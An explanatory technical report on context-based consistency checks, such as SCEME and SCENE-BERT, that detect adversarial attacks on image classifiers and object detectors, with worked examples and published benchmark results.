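# Context and Consistency Checks for Detecting Adversarial Inputs, and the Attacks That Evade Them

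## Adversarial inputs, context, and how a consistency check works

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. Even a slight alteration can work. For example, an image classifier may label a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a few black and white stickers, though any driver would still recognise it. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks. Researchers have since developed defences, but according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, even the most promising ones reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

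A consistency check tests whether a neural network's answer fits the rest of the input, without changing the network. For example, speed limit signs rarely stand at pedestrian crossings, so one that appears there is suspicious. "Context" means the statistical or logical relationships among the parts of an input, such as which objects occur together in a photograph or which header values go together in a network packet. The check flags an input that violates relationships learned from benign data or relationships that every valid input must obey.

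This report covers what NIST calls evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained. Popular accounts sometimes confuse these with poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Route Fifty's *What's wrong with this picture?* illustrates context well with a horse standing in a hospital, but it attributes the stop-sign result to mislabelled training images. In fact, the researchers trained their classifiers on standard sign datasets and attacked them by altering the sign.

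### How large a change, and where

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) gives the usual definition of an adversarial input. Let $C(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to a natural input $x$. An input $x'$ is adversarial if it is close to $x$ and $C(x') \neq C(x)$. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks a false label $t$ in advance and achieves $C(x') = t$.

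"Close" needs a measure. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ, the $L_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. An $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ therefore means

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

Pixel values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255. With $\epsilon = 8$ the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8, but may do so to every pixel at once. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) sets it out, spends that whole allowance in one step:

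$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x,y)$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and the attacker changes the pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Stronger versions take many small steps instead of one.

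The limit is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that such distances do not measure perceptual similarity adequately, and that small geometric transformations of an image can also fool a classifier. The limit also constrains only pixels, so an attack can produce a false label that makes no sense where it appears. A consistency check is designed to detect such labels.

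All this assumes a digital attack, in which the attacker edits the numbers that reach the model. A physical attack, which changes the object in front of the camera, is harder. The attacker cannot edit the background, the printer must reproduce the colours, the camera must register the change, and the effect must survive different distances and angles. Physical perturbations are therefore usually visible, so attackers disguise them. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes stickers shaped to look like graffiti. They made a classifier read a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of photographs from fixed positions and in 84.8% of frames from a moving car. However, the researchers cropped each image to the sign before classifying it, whereas a car must first find the sign.

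At the time, researchers disagreed about whether such signs would fool detectors, which have to locate the sign themselves. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the signs did not yet fool them. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted the method in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their poster hid a stop sign from the detector YOLO v2 in 72.5% of outdoor video frames and from another detector, Faster R-CNN, in 40.2%.

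Commercial products are even harder to attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four production car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate model and car, 28 had no effect. One likely reason is that the cars store a detected sign until they pass it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while one who wants to plant a false sign needs to succeed only once. Most of the literature on consistency checks reports success rates against research models, which may not carry over to commercial products.

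### What an object detector does, and how it goes wrong

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, whereas an object detector finds several objects and draws a labeled box around each. Much of the work on context in vision targets Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015).

In the first stage, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features, typically with about 2,400 positions. A small network then slides over the grid. At each position it starts with nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. It adjusts the edges of each box and gives it an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object rather than background. This produces roughly 21,600 candidate boxes. The detector discards low-scoring and near-duplicate candidates and keeps a few hundred as region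 proposals; 300 were enough for the accuracy that Ren and colleagues reported. In the second stage, the detector uses the features inside each proposal to label it with a category or as "background" and to refine the box. Single-shot detectors such as YOLO v2 skip the separate proposal stage and predict boxes and labels for every grid cell in one pass.

An attacker can want three different things from such a system, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, lay out:

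- A miscategorisation attack makes the detector give an object the wrong label.
- A hiding attack makes it miss an object, either because its confidence falls too low or because it labels the region as background.
- An appearing attack makes it report an object where there is only background.

Li and colleagues assumed that attackers target the second stage, because they knew of no attacks on the first, the proposal stage. This assumption matters because, if the proposal stage still works, a hidden stop sign leaves a region labelled "background" that a check can examine. They found that fewer than 1% of hiding attacks left no proposed region.

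Researchers used context for object recognition before they used it for defence. Earlier systems re-scored detected objects according to how well they went together, and later ones built relations between objects into the network itself. The drawback is that a model may rely on the objects that usually appear with an object instead of on the object itself. *Stranger Things* (2026) describes this shortcut as well documented for older architectures and less so for current ones.

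### The general form of the check

Suppose the model has given some part $x$ of an input the label $c$. The part may be a region of a photograph or a packet in a connection. The check computes features $f(x)$ that describe the part and how it relates to the other parts; a vector that joins the two kinds of feature is a context profile. Beforehand, the defender has used benign data to learn how $f(x)$ is distributed for each label, $p(f(x) \mid c)$. The check converts the mismatch between the features and the label into an anomaly score $s$, and applies a threshold $\tau$:

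$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad s\big(f(x), c\big) > \tau.$$

An obvious choice of score is $-\log p(f(x) \mid c)$, which is large when the features would be rare for that label.

The check depends on conditioning on $c$. The context profile of a stop sign at a junction is ordinary for a stop sign and becomes unusual only when the detector labels the object a speed limit sign. A simple attack changes the label but leaves most of the profile unchanged, and the check measures the resulting mismatch. An attacker who can also change the profile to fit the new label can therefore remove the mismatch.

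A context profile may contain thousands of numbers, and estimating a probability density over that many is difficult. Many systems use an autoencoder instead. This is a network with a narrow middle: an encoder $h$ compresses the profile $z$ into a short code, and a decoder $g$ rebuilds the profile from the code. The defender trains the pair on benign profiles until the output matches the input closely. Because the code is too short to hold everything, the network can succeed only by learning the regularities that benign profiles share. A profile that lacks those regularities comes back distorted, and the reconstruction error

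$$e(z) = \| z - g(h(z)) \|$$

serves as the anomaly score. SCEME, the system that Li and colleagues built, trains one autoencoder per category and applies the one that belongs to the predicted label. Reconstruction error is only a proxy for improbability, though. Nothing guarantees that an autoencoder rebuilds every unfamiliar input badly.

Consistency checks of the same form can use quite different methods. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021) uses a language model to predict each detected object from the others, then scores the whole image by the object that fits worst.

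The defender also chooses $\tau$ from benign data, for instance at the value that only 1% of benign inputs exceed. The check therefore needs no examples of attacks, which is an advantage over detectors that must train on perturbed samples and may recognise only the kinds they were trained on. But the benign data must resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, since a check trained on city streets may well flag many benign farm scenes.

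Some relationships don't have to be learned from data. For example, the total byte count in a record of network traffic must equal the sum of the packet sizes. This kind of hard rule, usually called a domain constraint, fits the general form with a score of 1 if a record breaks it and 0 otherwise. No valid record breaks the rule, so in principle it raises no false alarms, whereas learned context always has exceptions, such as stop signs in workshops and on bedroom walls. NIST reports that attack methods designed for images often produce infeasible inputs when applied to network data, because they ignore such constraints. But an attacker who knows the rule can satisfy it exactly by recomputing the total. The rule then provides no further evidence, while a learned score still comes in degrees.

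### A stop sign at a crossing

A small example shows where the evidence comes from. The counts in it are invented. Suppose a defender has 10,000 benign street photographs.

| Photographs containing (invented figures) | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a crossing | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| a stop sign | 800 | 0.08 |
| a speed limit sign | 800 | 0.08 |
| a stop sign and a crossing | 640 | 0.064 |
| a speed limit sign and a crossing | 20 | 0.002 |

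Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2 \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

It is zero when $a$ and $b$ are independent, positive when they attract each other and negative when they avoid each other. If signs and crossings were independent, each kind of sign would share a photograph with a crossing 160 times in 10,000. Stop signs do so four times as often as that, and speed limit signs an eighth as often:

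$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{stop}, \text{crossing}) = \log_2 \frac{0.064}{0.08 \times 0.2} = \log_2 4 = 2$$

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{speed limit}, \text{crossing}) = \log_2 \frac{0.002}{0.08 \times 0.2} = \log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = -3$$

Now an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign at a crossing, and the detector reports a speed limit sign. If the anomaly score is the negative of the PMI and the threshold is 1, the check flags this false label, which scores 3. The true label would have scored −2 and passed. The gap of 5 means that a crossing is $2^5 = 32$ times as probable beside a stop sign (0.8) as beside a speed limit sign (0.025).

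The check also raises false alarms, because 20 of the 800 genuine speed limit signs (2.5%) stand near a crossing and it flags all of them. Suppose attackers alter one in a hundred of the 640 stop signs at crossings. That makes about six attacks against 20 false alarms. Although the evidence of 32 to 1 is strong, fewer than a quarter of the flags point to an attack, because attacks are rare.

We can repeat the exercise with two labels that suit the scene equally well. In an invented set of 10,000 photographs of homes, 2,000 show a sofa. Dogs appear in 1,000 photographs, 400 of which also show a sofa, and cats appear in 500, 200 of which do.

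$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{dog}, \text{sofa}) = \log_2 \frac{0.04}{0.1 \times 0.2} = 1 \qquad \mathrm{PMI}(\text{cat}, \text{sofa}) = \log_2 \frac{0.02}{0.05 \times 0.2} = 1$$

If an attacker makes the detector call the dog a cat, the score does not change. Any threshold strict enough to flag the false cat also flags every genuine cat in a room with a sofa. Better probability estimates would not help, because the sofa is equally probable under both labels and so gives no evidence about which is right. The same problem can occur with other pairs of labels. Two speed limit signs with different numbers probably appear among much the same objects, and the difference matters to a driver. The remaining evidence is in the appearance of the region itself.

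*ContextShift* (2026) uses a normalised version of PMI to score how well object categories from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, suit the scene types in another dataset, Places365. The scores correlate positively with the co-occurrence patterns of five detectors, which suggests that the detectors learn at least some of these statistics in training. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) adds up an object's PMI with everything else in a scene to find objects that would be plausible there but are absent. It sets the PMI to zero for pairs that never occur together. That may suit a search for plausible objects, but it would be a mistake in a consistency check, because a pair that had never occurred together would count as neutral when it should be the most suspicious.

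### Measuring a check, and what the attacker knows

The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the check wrongly flags, and the detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both. ROC-AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The dog and cat example above would give 0.5. Li and colleagues tested a check based on co-occurrence statistics alone as a baseline against miscategorisation attacks. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.546 and 0.810, so useful checks evidently need more information than which objects tend to appear together.

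ROC-AUC can overstate how useful a check is, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. A false positive rate of 10%, for example, is intolerable in a car that processes many frames a second. It also matters whether researchers count false positives per region or per image. A check that tests 300 regions per image and wrongly flags 0.2% of them raises an average of 0.6 false alarms per clean image.

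Two further measures apply to attacks on a protected system. The fooling rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the model give the wrong output the attacker wants. The bypass rate is the share of those successful attacks that the check fails to flag. *ADC* (2021), which presents attacks designed to pass context checks, reports typical figures of over 85% for fooling the detector and over 80% for evading the check. If the second figure counts only attacks that fooled the detector, about 68% of attempts do both.

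All of these numbers depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the models fully, including their parameters. A gray-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker knows neither. A black-box attacker can still send queries and study the answers, or develop the attack on a substitute model, since such attacks often transfer to the target.

Those terms don't specify whether the attacker knows the protected model, the check, or both. Carlini and Wagner classify attackers by what they know about the detector of adversarial inputs. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware that the detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and how the defender trained it, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also has its parameters. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it must pass is called an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues assume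 a strong white-box attacker with full access to Faster R-CNN and its training data, but the attacks in their experiments optimise against Faster R-CNN alone, so they are zero-knowledge attacks with respect to the check.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods, all for small images of single digits or objects, and their results show how much an attacker's knowledge of the detector can matter. One method caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner optimised the attack directly against the defended model, it succeeded every time, and the average size of the perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 in $L_2$ distance.

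## Checking each image region against learned context inside the detector

SCEME (Structure ContExt ModEl) runs alongside a trained Faster R-CNN and checks every region the detector labels. It takes context from the detector's internal features, which hold far more information than the final list of object names. Li and colleagues describe it as the first defence of object detectors to check for context inconsistency.

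### A graph over the proposed regions

For each region $i$ that the first stage proposes, Faster R-CNN pools the convolutional features inside the box into a fixed-length vector $r_i$. The second stage uses this vector to choose a label, so $r_i$ mostly describes what the region looks like. SCEME treats every region as a node in a graph and links each node to all the others. It also adds a node $s$ whose features describe the whole scene.

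The links can carry four kinds of context:

- Same-object context: several proposals usually cover one object, and their labels should agree.
- Object-object context: some objects tend to occur together, at typical relative positions and sizes.
- Object-background context: some objects tend to appear against particular backgrounds, such as boats on water.
- Object-scene context: an object should suit the image as a whole.

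An attention mechanism learns how much weight each region should give to every other region, based on their location, scale and appearance. Li and colleagues could not program these links according to what each region contains, because the proposed regions are not labeled with the object or piece of background they cover.

The design follows *Structure Inference Net* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018), which built a similar graph only to improve detection. It kept 128 proposals per image. On the 2007 test set of PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 object categories, mean average precision (a standard accuracy measure for detectors) rose from 73.2% for Faster R-CNN to 76.0%. In a separate test, scene information alone improved the result for boats by more than six points. However, context can mislead the network when a benign scene is unusual. Scene information led it to label an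 aeroplane on a river as a boat, although plain Faster R-CNN had labelled the aeroplane correctly.

### Messages and gates

Each node updates its features through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that merges a stored vector with an incoming one. GRUs usually process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. In SCEME the stored vector is the region's own features $r$, and the incoming vector $v$ is a message from elsewhere in the image. As Liu and colleagues set out the equations, the GRU first computes two gates:

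$$\gamma_r = \sigma(W_r[v, r]), \qquad \gamma_u = \sigma(W_u[v, r]).$$

Here $[v, r]$ is the two vectors joined end to end, $W_r$ and $W_u$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes every entry into the range from 0 to 1. The GRU then computes a candidate $\tilde r$ and mixes it with the old features:

$$\tilde r = \tanh\big(Wv + U(\gamma_r \odot r)\big), \qquad r_{\text{new}} = \gamma_u \odot r + (1 - \gamma_u) \odot \tilde r.$$

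The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The reset gate $\gamma_r$ controls how much of each old feature goes into the candidate. The update gate $\gamma_u$ controls how much of each old feature is kept. A value near 1 keeps the old feature, and a value near 0 replaces it with the candidate.

SCEME has two of these units. The scene GRU receives the scene features $s$ as its message. The region GRU receives a weighted sum of all the other regions,

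$$v_i = \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\, r_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that region $i$ gives to region $j$. SCEME averages the outputs of the two units and uses the result to predict the region's category and refine its box. Li and colleagues train all this as an ordinary object detector, keeping the weights of the original Faster R-CNN fixed. The training involves no attacks.

For the defence, the gates matter more than the improved predictions. The GRU computes each gate from both the region and the message, so the gate's value depends on how the two combine. In an invented example, a region has a single feature, $r = 1$, and its gate is $\sigma(2v + r)$, where $v$ is the message from its surroundings. The same region then has a gate of $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$ when $v = 1$ and $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$ when $v = -1$. Training also shapes the gates to help recognise objects, which gives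 some reason to expect them to respond to relationships typical of a category.

The gate values are still an indirect record of context. The region GRU receives a single sum over all the other regions, so no separate value records a relation such as "a sign beside a crossing". The gate values also change when $r$ changes, even if nothing around the region has changed.

A region's own features are often enough to identify the object, so the network could learn to ignore the messages and still perform well, and the gates would then contain little about context. To prevent this, Li and colleagues apply dropout during training, randomly setting some of the node features to zero before they enter SCEME. If part of a computer mouse's appearance is missing, a laptop in a nearby region becomes useful evidence, which encourages the network to use context as well as appearance. Li and colleagues did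 not publish a comparison with and without dropout, so its contribution is unknown.

### From profile to flag

Two units with two gates each yield four gate vectors. Joined to the node features, they form the context profile:

$$x = [r, \gamma_{u1}, \gamma_{u2}, \gamma_{r1}, \gamma_{r2}].$$

The gates are the profile's "edge features" because they describe links in the graph. Li and colleagues collect profiles from the training images, sort them by the category that Faster R-CNN predicted, and train one autoencoder for each category and one for background. Each autoencoder compresses node features and edge features separately, then together. A large reconstruction error can therefore mean that the region looks unusual for its label, that its gates are unusual for that label, or that only the combination is unusual.

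At test time, SCEME passes each region's profile to the autoencoder for the label Faster R-CNN assigned to that region, then compares the reconstruction error with a single threshold shared by all categories. If a hiding attack makes Faster R-CNN label an object's region as background, the profile goes to the background autoencoder, which has learned to reconstruct the profiles of regions without objects.

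SCEME takes its profile from inside Faster R-CNN, so a defender who changes the detector must train SCEME again. SCEME also cannot run on single-stage detectors such as YOLO, so some of the same researchers later built a check on the list of detected objects instead.

### The attacks and the baselines

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on PASCAL VOC, which averages 2.3 objects per image, and on COCO, which averages 7.7. They ran miscategorisation, hiding and appearing attacks, each in a digital and a physical version. The digital attacks used the multi-step form of the Fast Gradient Sign Method and changed only pixels inside the box around one object. The physical attacks used smooth sticker patterns in printable colours, confined to the object's surface. The researchers added these stickers to the photographs digitally, so the attacker had perfect control over how they appeared.

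Although that control favoured the attacker, the attack was restricted to one object, which helped the defence because the rest of the scene was still evidence against the false label. None of the experiments included an adaptive attack, and *ADC* later used one to defeat SCEME.

Many of COCO's 80 categories have too few examples to train an autoencoder, so Li and colleagues trained autoencoders for only 11 categories, plus one for background. Ten were the categories with the most profiles: car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow and cat. They added stop signs because attacks on them had attracted much attention. The experiments counted only false labels from this set. On PASCAL VOC, all 20 categories had an autoencoder.

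One of the three baselines, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), runs a classifier twice, on the original image and on a simplified copy with fewer colours or smoother pixels. Simplifying the image tends to remove small adversarial changes, so a large difference between the two predictions suggests an attack. On whole-image classifiers, this caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits and 85% on two sets of natural images, with about 5% false positives. Those attacks did not account for the defence, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that existing attacks could readily evade it with stronger settings.

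Li and colleagues chose Feature Squeezing because it was the only one of the nine earlier detection methods they compared that worked on large images, needed no attacked samples for training and could be extended to single regions. To adapt it, they trained a separate classifier on cropped objects and kept the original squeezing settings. This may have put Feature Squeezing at a disadvantage, because the attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, and if a perturbation did not also fool the separate classifier, squeezing had little to undo. A later test suggests that the separate classifier was not the only problem. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* applied squeezing to the detector itself and reported ROC-AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.53 for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, though 0.75 to 0.79 for YOLO.

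The second baseline, the co-occurrence graph, used only counts of how often categories appear together. It linked the region under test to the other leading proposals, up to 20 in all, and compared the relationships implied by the region's label with those in the training data. The counts do not cover background, so this method could not address hiding or appearing attacks. It also had nothing to compare in an image with a single object.

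The third was SCEME with the gates removed from the profile, so the autoencoders received only $r$. The table gives the ROC-AUC for every combination.

| Attack | Feature Squeezing | Co-occurrence graph | SCEME, node features only | SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC** | | | | |
| Digital miscategorisation | 0.724 | 0.675 | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| Digital hiding | 0.620 | – | 0.976 | 0.981 |
| Digital appearing | 0.597 | – | 0.828 | 0.869 |
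| Physical miscategorisation | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Physical hiding | 0.661 | – | 0.964 | 0.976 |
| Physical appearing | 0.653 | – | 0.927 | 0.970 |
| **COCO** | | | | |
| Digital miscategorisation | 0.681 | 0.605 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Digital hiding | 0.682 | – | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Digital appearing | 0.578 | – | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Physical miscategorisation | 0.699 | 0.546 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
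| Physical hiding | 0.687 | – | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Physical appearing | 0.540 | – | 0.971 | 0.989 |

SCEME scores above 0.95 in nine of the twelve cases and beats Feature Squeezing by at least 0.19 in all twelve. Its lowest scores are for digital appearing attacks. These scores are for individual regions, but a user may want to know whether the whole image is safe. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships* also tested SCEME on whole images from PASCAL VOC, scoring each image by its worst region. The results for digital attacks were similar, at 0.93 for miscategorisation, 0.95 for hiding and 0.87 for appearing. COCO was left out because SCEME could not learn its rare categories well, according to the paper's supplementary material (2021).

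### How much of the detection comes from context

The version without gates already performs well. Adding them raises the ROC-AUC by 0.005 to 0.076, depending on the attack. By a rough calculation, node features alone achieve 80% to 99% of SCEME's margin over chance (0.5), which suggests that most of the detection does not depend on the explicit model of relationships.

The autoencoders may be acting as a second check on appearance. An attack only has to shift a region's features enough to change the classifier's output. The shifted features may still be unlike those of a typical member of the new category, in which case an autoencoder trained on that category will reconstruct them poorly. The results for hiding attacks fit this explanation. Node features alone give a score of 0.976 for detecting digital hiding attacks on both datasets, presumably because a region that contains a whole object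 differs greatly from real background.

SCEME missed two attacks, one that changed a bird's label to "boat" and another that changed a horse's to "dining table". Both labels clashed with the rest of the scene, and a check based on co-occurrence alone caught them. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships* suggests that SCEME's autoencoders may focus on visual features at the expense of context.

The ablation measures the benefit of modelling relationships explicitly, on top of whatever context the features already hold, so it does not show that context contributes almost nothing. Li and colleagues note that each value deep in Faster R-CNN depends on a wide area of the image, eventually all of it, so the node features contain some context. Other work confirms that detectors use an object's surroundings. When *ContextShift* moved single objects onto new natural backgrounds, the number that Faster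 R-CNN missed more than tripled. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) used a patch that touched no object of interest to stop YOLO from detecting a chosen category.

### Stop signs at low false positive rates

That benefit is larger when the false positive rate must be low. Li and colleagues took 1,000 altered stop signs from COCO, all of which Faster R-CNN mislabelled, and measured the share each check caught at several false positive rates.

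| False positive rate (per region) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 8% |
| SCEME, node features only | 33% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 91% |
| SCEME | 54% | 67% | 74% | 89% | 93% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the gates add only two percentage points to the detection rate. At 0.1% they add 21, so SCEME catches about 1.6 times as many altered signs as it does with node features alone (Li and colleagues say "almost twice"). A strict threshold flags only very unusual regions. Many altered signs probably don't look unusual enough on their own, and the mismatch in the gates pushes them past the threshold. Comparing only ROC-AUC would largely hide this benefit. At a 10% false positive rate, Feature Squeezing catches less than the 10% of attacks that random guessing would catch.

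Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high for a vehicle, because the rate is per region. With the 128 region proposals per image that Liu and colleagues used, it amounts to about one false alarm for every eight clean images.

The stop-sign study also differs from the example that motivated it, because COCO has no category for speed limit signs and the detector couldn't mislabel a stop sign as one. Most of the available false labels were animals, furniture or tableware, which seldom appear at road junctions. A stop sign mislabeled as a giraffe should be easier to detect than one mislabeled as another road sign. The result is encouraging for stop signs in general, but it doesn't establish that SCEME would catch the attack that matters most to a driver, in which a stop sign is mislabeled as a speed limit sign.

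### More objects, and a person wrongly flagged

If relationships between objects did most of the work, SCEME should improve steadily as scenes become fuller. For digital miscategorisation attacks it does not:

| Objects in the image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, PASCAL VOC | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.890 | 0.912 |
| ROC-AUC, COCO | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.952 | 0.965 |

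On both datasets the score is highest for images with one object, where object-object context cannot help. Li and colleagues suggest that the score falls at first in fuller scenes because the objects are smaller and give less same-object context, then recovers as the growing number of other objects makes up for this loss. The recovery on COCO fits this explanation, as do the results for digital appearing attacks on PASCAL VOC, where the score rises from 0.829 with one object to 0.968 with six.

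Li and colleagues argue that same-object context helps detection because scores rise with the number of proposals covering the attacked object. On PASCAL VOC, the score for digital miscategorisation rises from 0.830 with one to three proposals to 0.950 with nine to twelve. But they count an attack as detected if SCEME flags any of the object's regions, so extra proposals may help just by giving SCEME more chances to flag one. Object size may also contribute, since large objects probably get more proposals.

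Appearing attacks offer a more direct test, because a false object that overlaps a real one should clash with the regions that already cover the real object. For digital appearing attacks on PASCAL VOC, the detection score is 0.748 when the false object overlaps nothing and 0.924 when the overlap is 40% to 50% of the area that the two boxes cover together. An attacker would therefore do better to place a false object on empty background.

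The links between regions can also spread the effect of an attack. In one example, Li and colleagues altered a horse so that Faster R-CNN mislabelled it, and SCEME flagged the unaltered, correctly labelled person beside it. The horse's altered features had entered the message to the person's region and changed its gates, so the autoencoder for "person" rebuilt the profile badly. Li and colleagues say this happened rarely, because appearance and the other kinds of context usually outweighed the disturbance, but they give no rate. Flagging the person is useful if the system only warns that something in the image is wrong, but a system that discards the flagged region loses a real person and may keep the false label on the horse.

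## Checking the list of detected objects with a language model

Yin, Li and colleagues introduced SCENE-BERT in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*. It turns the detector's output into a sentence in which each object is a word, and uses a language model to find words that don't fit. It needs only the category and rough position of each detected object, so it can work with almost any detector, whereas SCEME depends on the internal features of Faster R-CNN.

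### From objects to words

SCENE-BERT divides the image into a three-by-three grid, with cells numbered 0 to 8 row by row from the top left. The centre of an object's box determines its cell, and each object becomes a word made of its cell number and category. An elephant in the right-hand cell of the middle row becomes (5, elephant). PASCAL VOC's 20 categories give 20 × 9 = 180 possible words, and COCO's 80 give 720. Because the cells are large, an attack that shifts a box slightly usually leaves the word unchanged. SCENE-BERT then sorts the words by cell number to form a sentence.

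A masked language model learns to predict hidden words from the rest of a sentence. Yin and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based model on each dataset's correct labels. The training needed no attacked images and didn't depend on a particular detector. A defender without labelled images could run a detector over clean photographs and train on its output instead.

To check a scene, SCENE-BERT hides each word in turn and looks up the confidence that the language model gives to the word the detector reported. The lowest confidence becomes the score of the whole scene:

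$$q = \min_i P(w_i \mid \text{all the other words}).$$

The check flags the image as suspicious if $q$ falls below a threshold. The reported word doesn't have to be the model's first choice, since several objects may fit the same gap, but a word missing from the model's list of predictions scores 0.

Taking the minimum lets a single implausible object trigger the alarm, however ordinary the others are. It also makes false alarms more likely in crowded scenes, because every extra genuine object is another chance of a low score.

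### An elephant, two cars and a truck

Yin and colleagues illustrate the encoding with a photograph that becomes the sentence (5, elephant), (7, car), (8, car), (8, truck). They don't give the model's confidences for this example, so the figures below are invented. The first column of figures shows the unaltered scene, and each of the others shows one attack.

| Word (invented confidences) | Unaltered | Truck becomes sink | Truck becomes bus | Elephant hidden |
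|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, elephant) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | – |
| (7, car) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| (8, car) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| (8, truck), or its false label | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **Score of the scene (minimum)** | **0.12** | **0.001** | **0.12** | **0.30** |

With a threshold of 0.05, the check passes the unaltered scene and flags the sink. The sink also lowers the confidence in the other three words, because it is now part of their context.

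The false bus passes the check. Its confidence is lower than the truck's was, but the elephant is still the least expected object in the scene, so the score does not change.

Hiding the elephant raises the score because three vehicles together are more ordinary than three vehicles and an elephant. The formula has terms only for reported objects, so hiding an object can lower the score only if its absence makes another object look odd.

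### Results

Yin and colleagues tested SCENE-BERT with Faster R-CNN and YOLO. They generated 10,000 attacks of each kind on each dataset, except for hiding attacks on PASCAL VOC, where there were too few objects to hide. They left out images with a single object, because a lone word has no context.

The table gives the ROC-AUC for whole images.

| Attack | Feature Squeezing | SCEME | SCENE-BERT |
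|---|---|---|---|
| **PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN** | | | |
| Miscategorisation | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Hiding | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Appearing | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| **PASCAL VOC, YOLO** | | | |
| Miscategorisation | 0.77 | – | 0.89 |
| Hiding | 0.75 | – | 0.74 |
| Appearing | 0.79 | – | 0.90 |
| **COCO, Faster R-CNN** | | | |
| Miscategorisation | 0.60 | – | 0.84 |
| Hiding | 0.74 | – | 0.55 |
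| Appearing | 0.60 | – | 0.85 |
| **COCO, YOLO** | | | |
| Miscategorisation | 0.66 | – | 0.86 |
| Hiding | 0.60 | – | 0.55 |
| Appearing | 0.67 | – | 0.88 |

The scores with the two detectors differ by at most 0.03, which supports the claim that the check does not depend on the detector. For miscategorisation and appearing attacks, SCENE-BERT scores close to or slightly above SCEME, even though it uses no information about an object's appearance.

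For hiding attacks, however, SCEME's 0.95 probably comes from the region that a hidden object leaves behind, which SCENE-BERT never receives. On COCO, where scenes contain more objects, SCENE-BERT's score drops to 0.55, little better than chance, and Feature Squeezing scores higher with both detectors. Yin and colleagues explain that removing one object from a full scene usually barely affects its consistency. The supplementary material gives the example of one person missing from a group.

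Including location in the score improves detection. When the researchers ignored the cell and scored only the category, the ROC-AUC on PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for miscategorisation, from 0.74 to 0.63 for hiding and from 0.88 to 0.84 for appearing attacks. The language model presumably still received the positions of the other objects, so these differences may understate how much location contributes.

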